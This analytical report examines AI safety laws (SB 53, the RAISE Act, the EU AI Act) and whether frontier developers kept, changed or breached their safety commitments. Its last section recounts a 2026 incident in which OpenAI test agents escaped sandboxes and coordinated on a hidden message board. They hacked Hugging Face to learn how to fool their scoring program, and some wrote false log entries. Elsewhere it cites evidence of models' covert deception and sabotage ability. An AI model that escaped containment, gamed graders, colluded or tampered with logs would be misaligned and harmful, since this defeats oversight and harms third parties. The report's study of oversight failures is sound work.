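| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, California | Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
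| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary commitments |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act, New York | The law's requirements |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315, Illinois | Disclosure statements |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 53, California | First state report on incidents; first official advice on whom the law should cover |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
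| 1 January 2028 | SB 315, Illinois | Frameworks and annual audits |
| 1 January 2028 | SB 813, California | Criteria for designating verification organisations |
| 1 January 2029 | AB 1405, California | Registry of auditors; ban on unregistered audits |

The delays give companies time to prepare and states time to hire staff. US regulators also phased in audits of companies' financial controls. But AI may progress faster than legislators expected. Anthropic has already said that its threshold for automated research has been met, and Illinois's first compulsory audit is more than a year away.

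### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If the developer with the biology filter commits to a monthly test and misses one, it has broken the law in California, whereas a commitment to test "periodically" would let it skip a month without risk. Its lawyers would probably recommend the vaguer wording even if its engineers intended to test every month.

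The effect could be worse for careful developers than for careless ones. A company that makes thirty precise commitments can break the law by missing any one of them, while a competitor that describes its approach to each of the ten subjects in a vague paragraph has very few commitments to miss. The law could therefore discourage the detailed frameworks that make compliance reviews possible.

There is no good measure yet of how much this happens. Zhu found that developers mostly weakened their commitments when they revised them, which is consistent with it, but competition could also explain the weakening, and some of the changes predate SB 53. Another possible sign is a developer keeping two documents, with the legal minimum in a compliance framework and its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy.

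That strategy might not work in California. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy counts as one. A company that boasted about the voluntary policy while ignoring it might also be making a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

The size of the fines also affects the incentive. For the developer that put six models into use before anyone signed off on their tests, California could seek up to $6 million if each case were a separate violation. Illinois could seek up to $16 million if a court also treated the last five as subsequent violations, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $16 million is 0.16% of revenue. The EU's ceiling for the same company would be $300 million.

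A company is unlikely to rewrite its whole framework in vaguer terms to avoid a $1 million fine, though it may well do so to avoid a lawsuit and news coverage of its violation. Low fines therefore reduce the incentive to be vague, but they also reduce the incentive to comply, and higher fines would increase both. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a sensible attorney general could ignore a test that was two days late and pursue a company that launched a model without testing it. Developers would have less to fear from precise commitments if the state announced such a policy in advance.

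Requiring more specific content would address the problem more directly. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early, because it will shape how the state manages risks for years. A regulator could require every framework to name a threshold, a test, a testing interval, a safeguard and a responsible officer for each risk. The company would still choose these, so it could commit to testing every three years, but it could no longer just say that it tests "periodically".

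Singer and colleagues also explain why legislators might hesitate to set the values in law. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. They disclose that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another contributor works for the California office that receives incident reports. Those interests are relevant when weighing their argument, but legislators do face this dilemma.

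Public comparison can discourage a company from choosing "every three years", but only if somebody with influence cares about the difference. SB 53 requires publication, so journalists, customers and legislators can compare frameworks, and a developer that weakens a commitment must publish its reasons. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to the frameworks in December 2025 suggest that publication alone had not yet had much effect on companies, although such comparisons were still new.

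None of the three states requires an adequacy audit, which would expose a weak framework even if the company followed it perfectly. An Illinois auditor must assess internal controls and can recommend better ways to comply, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is set too high. California's designated verification organisations would be better suited to that question, since the state will select them for their expertise in assessing risk. But experts still disagree about what is adequate, so a compulsory verdict could reflect the auditor's opinions more than any settled standard. Auditors could at first publish their criticisms without issuing a pass or fail.

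EU law addresses the incentive problem most strongly, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks say. A developer that removed the monthly filter test from its framework would still have to show the Commission that it was controlling the risk, and a vague framework would make this harder to show. The Commission must then decide what counts as sufficient, which takes far more expertise than checking whether a company ran a scheduled test.

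## Have developers kept their commitments when deadlines and thresholds arrived?

Developers have kept some commitments on time and others late. When a commitment would have been burdensome to keep, they have usually changed it before it was due. Few clear breaches are on the public record, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a company, and many possible breaches are disputed because the commitments are vaguely worded.

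The table sorts fifteen commitments by outcome. "Changed" means the developer weakened or removed the commitment before having to act on it. "Disputed" means people can reasonably disagree about whether the developer complied.

| Developer | Commitment | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finish a round of tests every three months | 2024 | Kept late |
| Anthropic | Draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 2024 | Breached |
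| Anthropic | Design tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer | 2024 | Breached |
| Anthropic | Use the autonomy tasks named in its policy, or update the policy | 2024 | Disputed |
| Google | Publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Disputed |
| xAI | Finish its framework within three months of the draft | May 2025 | Kept late |
| Anthropic | Define tests for the level after ASL-3 | May 2025 | Changed |
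| Anthropic | Protect model weights from most insiders under ASL-3 | May 2025 | Changed |
| Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model might need them | May 2025 | Kept |
| OpenAI | Release no model above medium risk | When a model exceeded it | Changed |
| Anthropic | Publish a sabotage report for models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Kept |
| OpenAI | Apply safeguards against a misaligned model | February 2026 | Disputed |
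| Anthropic | Pause if it lacked adequate protections | At the next threshold | Changed |
| Anthropic | Publish a risk discussion when it deploys a much more capable model | By April 2026 | Disputed |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | August 2026 | Kept |

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Anthropic accounts for eleven of the fifteen cases mainly because it publishes precise commitments and logs its changes. A developer with no capability thresholds, such as Naver, can't miss one. The table leaves out the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company doesn't treat as hard commitments.

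### Deadlines for publishing documents

The Seoul commitments had the clearest deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the last days before the summit. But ten months later, METR still counted no framework from eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed.

Some of the eight developers have a partial excuse, because they published something close to a framework or signed after the Seoul summit and had less time. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI signed at the summit and published nothing close to a framework. They are the clearest examples of developers missing a deadline, and they faced no penalty.

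xAI published a draft framework in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without comment from the company, and the final version appeared in August. In July, between the two dates, xAI had released Grok 4, so its most capable model came out while its framework was still a draft.

Whether Google kept its Seoul commitments depends on what counts as a release. It gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Google had described the March version as experimental, and the model card came before the general release in June, so by Google's definition the card was on time. But an experimental model that anyone can use carries much the same risks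 as a finished one, so the parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the commitment.

### Anthropic's own list of lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its requirements:

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | The extra time improved the tests | Lengthened the interval from three months to six |
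| It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and the policy was ambiguous | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of substantially underestimating the model was low | Began tracking the omissions |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence | Dropped the fixed buffer in favour of informal estimates |

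Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these four lapses, since outsiders could not have found most of what it reported. But it responded to two of them by relaxing the rule it had broken, and only one change, tracking missing techniques, clearly made its practice stricter.

The longer interval has a sensible explanation. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that drew replies from an Anthropic employee, points out that the old rule seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when the company doesn't know how long a round will take. The new rule instead sets when a full round should begin.

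But the post's author found a gap in the new rule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, without saying how often. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could exceed the six-month interval without breaking the rule. The author did not expect Anthropic to do this, but wanted a commitment that outsiders could state precisely and compare with other companies' commitments.

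The author and the employee disagreed mainly about how Anthropic had described the missing techniques, since both believed that the model was below the thresholds. Anthropic had written in its earlier report on Claude 3 that it had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities, which seemed to contradict its later claim that this risk was low. The employee replied that the tests had missed a significant amount, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better tests would not have changed the result.

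The author had accused Anthropic of wrongly describing a threshold on the autonomy tasks as a mere warning line. Another commenter compared the documents and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, though it may have used a poor warning test. The author then withdrew the accusation. Outside critics can also be wrong, especially when the text is confusing.

Anthropic's list may also have been incomplete. A commenter on the same post says that Anthropic never published a further list of security measures, although the original policy had tied it to a RAND report that came out in May 2024. Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 security measures that October, which may have been a late substitute.

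Besides fixing the four lapses, Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite stopped specifying tests in advance. According to the changelog in the company's current policy, this was because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Both points are reasonable. The new method probably produced better tests, but it made breaches harder to identify because there was no longer a fixed list of tasks to depart from.

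### ASL-3 safeguards and the promises around them

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the best example of a developer keeping a demanding commitment when a threshold arrived. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the safeguards' classifiers largely because of the policy. Staff across the company then had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, decide who could be exempt, and get partners who sell access to Claude to apply the same rules.

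Karnofsky is less sure that all this effort was worthwhile, since the company could have directed it at other risks. He is a senior employee who worked on the policy, so he is not neutral, but his doubt makes his account more credible.

Anthropic changed two related commitments shortly before they fell due. It had promised to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before it activated ASL-3, it dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would be simpler to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

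When Claude Opus 4 came out, a freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The journalist later added a response from Anthropic and a clarification. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, and the page itself didn't highlight it.

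The other change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it took effect. In the earlier version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic had promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk", but the new version no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave two reasons besides its argument about jailbreaks. It said that few employees would be able to steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. It also said that the danger at its AI research threshold came mostly from a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

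Karnofsky has since described confusion inside Anthropic about what the standard meant. Some staff thought it required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees. He says Anthropic probably met that weaker requirement even without limiting how much data could leave its systems, which was one of its main new measures.

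This makes the critics' suspicion more plausible. If the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic would probably have missed its own standard when it took effect. Karnofsky does not say that Anthropic changed the text for this reason, and the company's argument about the threat may still be right. But a developer that rewrites a requirement a week before the deadline should expect people to doubt its reasons, and an outside reviewer could have determined which reading staff were following.

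### The limits on dangerous releases

OpenAI changed one of its main limits on model releases in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar model.

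The change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model with excellent protections could have qualified as medium. Still, OpenAI removed an explicit ceiling about three months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so nobody will know how it would have applied the old rule to that product.

Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could at first relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

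Karnofsky explains the reasons more fully than the official announcement does. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Crossing them would have required security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve in that time without pausing, potentially for years. The work also lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 effort because the goal seemed out of reach.

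He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but his account is unusually direct evidence that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

He rejects waiting until the commitment was about to bind. He argues that this would have left staff with two incompatible plans and taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

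Critics object mainly to what Anthropic had let people believe. A comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that in nearly every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees described it as an explicit commitment that the commenter should hold the company to. Karnofsky was an exception. Mowshowitz argues that the new version contains only soft commitments and aspirations. That is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic must still publish Risk Reports and commission a yearly review of its procedures. But he is right that few of the remaining requirements would force it to hold back a model.

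The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. There is no public evidence that the two decisions were connected, though some readers found the timing suspicious. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the policy change for about a year.

Anthropic followed its procedure for amending the policy, so removing the pledge was not a breach. The company also published its reasons and its critics could respond, which is better than quietly ignoring the rule. But the removal meant that nobody ever observed whether Anthropic would pause when its policy required it, so the pledge cannot be counted as kept either.

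### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and California's new AI safety law. The group said that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

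OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

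Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That criticism is strong even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because when a company waits to explain a requirement until it would apply, readers cannot tell whether the explanation is honest or merely convenient.

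It is harder to tell whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, its safety report, contains evidence both for and against. Of fifteen simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed twelve at least once, while its predecessor completed eight. One of the new successes required it to keep control of a compromised machine over unreliable connections, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

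But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. A model can improve at working independently and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, so the report's findings are consistent.

However, OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability in substitute tests. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might have reached the opposite result. Which question was correct depends on the framework's wording, which OpenAI concedes is unclear.

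The evidence on whether the model would misbehave is also mixed. Apollo Research reported low but non-zero rates of covert deception and found the model more capable than earlier models of sabotaging AI research. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

Even if the safeguards were due, California would have to show what was missing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, quotes the standard that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk" from a misaligned model and calls it very vague. The allegation is plausible but unproven, and the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

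Critics made more serious claims after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Some told Fortune that an internal model seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). State attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

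### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026, people began to claim that Anthropic had broken the policy it had rewritten six weeks earlier. The detailed case comes from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP* (2026). An AI-generated news article repeated the claim within days but cited only the post, so it added no independent evidence.

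The post concerns two rules in version 3.0. The first required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The second gave it 30 days to publish such a discussion after it determined that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos on 7 April, the day it announced the model. It was giving Mythos to a group of large technology, security and financial companies for defensive cybersecurity work, and to more than 40 other organisations. But Anthropic said in the announcement that many of the large companies had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving them access counts as public deployment, the update was several weeks late.

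The policy did not define "public deployment". One commenter argued that the phrase naturally means a member of the public can use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* states that the company decided not to make the model generally available. On that reading, the rule did not require a discussion, and Anthropic published one voluntarily.

The author replies that Anthropic's own document suggests the opposite. In explaining why it was publishing the assessment, Anthropic quoted the rule on public deployment and called Mythos significantly more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic therefore seems to have considered the April release public, and if so, it is hard to see why earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies did not also count as public. The commenter suggests that the paragraph may have been left over from an earlier document or from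 a plan for a general release. That is possible, but a company should be able to explain why it complied without appealing to a drafting error.

The author is much less sure whether Anthropic complied with the rule on internal use. Staff had access from 24 February, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant additional risks. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as a significant additional risk. If Anthropic never made the determination, or made it late enough, it did not miss the deadline.

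The author thinks these details matter little for catastrophic risk in themselves, but would like Anthropic to be able to follow a checklist. It is unclear whether Anthropic has publicly answered the complaint. Anthropic has since revised its rules on updates about individual models, but the July version still starts the 30 days when Anthropic makes its determination, and sets no deadline for making one. Anthropic could close that loophole by starting the 30 days on the first day staff use a model.

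### Studies that score promises against conduct

The closest thing to an assessment of whether developers kept their promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on subjects such as testing, security and marking AI-generated content. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%.

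The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5), close to the overall average for all commitments. Much of the difference between companies on this commitment may come from whether they published anything about it.

The study is still useful because it applies the same questions to every company, including those nobody has accused of anything. But the White House commitments had no capability thresholds, so the study can't show what companies do when a model crosses one.

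In the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, from summer 2026, experts graded the quality of companies' practices. A company that had promised very little could keep every promise and still earn a D. The grades are therefore weak evidence on whether developers keep their word, though they help readers judge whether the promises were worth making.

Neither study captures the weakening that Zhu found when developers revised their frameworks. A better scorecard would list the commitments in force on a given date and record whether the developer later met, missed or changed each one.

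### Did developers keep commitments better when outsiders checked?

At first sight, developers seem more likely to keep commitments when outsiders review their work. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and parts of its February and August Risk Reports, and Anthropic kept its commitments to publish them all. The August report, which Mowshowitz examines in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came about six months after the February one, near the limit the policy allows. None of the disputed or breached commitments in the table had a published outside compliance review at the time.

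But this comparison is almost no evidence that METR's reviews had an effect, because the pattern would look the same if they had none. METR could review a report only if Anthropic had written it, so a commitment to publish a report could hardly appear in the reviewed group unless Anthropic had kept it or was about to.

The evidence is also subject to other selection biases. All of the reviewed commitments belong to Anthropic, which invited the reviews and may have been more likely to keep its promises anyway. Developers are also more willing to let outsiders review work they are proud of. Anthropic's 2024 lapses are known only because it disclosed them, so a company that had worse lapses but didn't disclose them would appear to have a better record.

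The GPT-5.3-Codex case shows that testing a model is different from checking whether its developer followed its safety framework. Apollo Research and Irregular both tested the model before its release, but neither assessed OpenAI's compliance. Their results gave both sides evidence about the model but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a rule.

The table also has too few commitments to show whether outside checks help developers keep them on time. It has fifteen, from four companies, and several are related. Even if outside checks raised the share of commitments kept on time from half to three-quarters, which would be a large effect, a study would need about 58 commitments with checks and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance.

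Public reporting may influence what developers do. Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic staff consider changing the ASL-3 safeguards, they often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the company's public report. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk. This is one employee's account of one company, and the pressure he describes comes from having to publish an explanation, whether or not anyone reviews it.

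Researchers could get a better answer if several developers let an outside body review a random selection of their commitments each year and check all of them at the end. Random selection would stop a developer from offering only its best work for review, and the final check would show how it had treated the commitments that weren't selected.

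## What did the security incidents of 2026 reveal about frameworks and outside checks?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had a published safety framework, an environment it had tested and staff on call to respond to alerts, but Hugging Face discovered the attack first.

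### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers without direct internet access. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report on 26 August:

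| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages in a shared software service and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to a cyber test and advised that it need not stop |
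| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face with credentials they had found online and copied private code | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
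| 19–21 July | An alert led staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the tests, connected them to the breach and disclosed its role |

When Hugging Face announced the breach, the company had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for eight days.

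Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" triggered one.

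### What the framework required

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework apparently still applied in July 2026. Under it, OpenAI required security controls for a model at the High level in cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, so its newer internal model presumably qualified too.

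OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure, writing in its framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. But it required the matching safeguards only for deployment. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a test is not a deployment, especially as only a few employees used the internal model. A critic could also reasonably reply that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which is both large-scale and internal.

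A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The agents found and used unknown flaws, and OpenAI itself wrote that they had attacked "hardened production environments", a phrase close to the framework's wording. This supports the critics who thought the internal model had reached Critical. However, hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries, so the attack is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model, apparently without declaring it Critical.

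The attack also exposed a weakness in frameworks based on capability thresholds. A developer runs tests to find out which level a model has reached, so the safeguards for that level may not be in place during the tests, when they are needed if the tests are dangerous. The public evidence suggests that the problem was mainly the framework's poor coverage of this risk, although OpenAI may also have breached the framework. An adequacy review could have identified the poor coverage even if OpenAI fully complied.

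When OpenAI disclosed its role, it promised to review the incident under the framework with its Safety Advisory Group (senior safety staff) and a board committee. According to the technical report, both reviewed the investigation and repairs, but the report has no section on whether OpenAI had followed the framework.

### What earlier checks had missed

METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, but a model evaluation does not cover the security of the developer's test environment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining several previously unknown flaws, so a competent outside reviewer might have missed them too.

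The gap in monitoring would have been much easier to find. OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning during many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but did not use them on these tests. A reviewer who checked which agents were monitored could have found the gap with little knowledge of cyberattacks.

A reviewer could also have followed the June alert through the company's records and asked why the test continued. Staff had noticed something wrong three times before the attack. The main failure was therefore in how OpenAI interpreted and passed on what its staff saw, which a model evaluation would not reveal.

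### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days on site in total.

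The reviewers received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They believed this program would check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. But OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

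The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined in. The investigators attribute this partly to a general tendency to help other agents.

The investigation left out much of what a compliance reviewer would want to know. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

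The investigators also couldn't run the internal model or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes, and they could not rule out that some agents had lied. They are therefore less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

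OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. One of these removed information about how the internal model was trained and used.

METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It stands by its findings, but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. This admission is unusually candid about how dependence on access can affect a reviewer.

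METR has proposed much broader investigations. According to The Decoder, these would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would fix the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### How the two reports compare

OpenAI's technical report covers more than METR's, including the warnings in May and June, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs. METR did not see it before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

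The reports agree that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents' motive was to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. OpenAI's summary is closer to METR's view, because it says agents often continued the attack days after finding the right answer. The motive matters for preventing another attack. If agents are after the answers, a developer can hide them better, but agents trying to deceive whatever program judges them are a more general problem.

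The reports also seem to conflict over whether agents altered their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its scoring programs and monitors. In about 7% of the records it received, METR found false entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the false entries it found were small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the records METR received, but neither report settles this. A company that relies on monitoring should let an outsider check whether agents have altered the logs its monitors use.

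OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. But its own review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the internal model, so the underlying behaviour was not new, even if the combination was rare. Wider patterns were outside METR's scope, so it could not test OpenAI's description.

### Risks from testing at other organisations

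Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests were misconfigured. Test environments at two of the leading developers therefore failed to contain their models.

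Outside testing can create the same risk, because reviewers often need versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and agents could escape from any organisation that runs one. METR says that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and it links to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

An outside test can also become a target. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents took over an application that someone outside OpenAI was using to run a related cyber test and launched part of the attack from it.

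In August, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra, its next major model, and would give its testing partners guidance and security measures (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). This is sensible, but stricter requirements will reduce the already small number of qualified reviewers. For the most dangerous tests, sharing a few well-secured facilities may be safer than having each reviewer build its own.

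### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and held back its largest planned training run. It announced both steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical. The large run was still on hold on 26 August.

It also required monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power.

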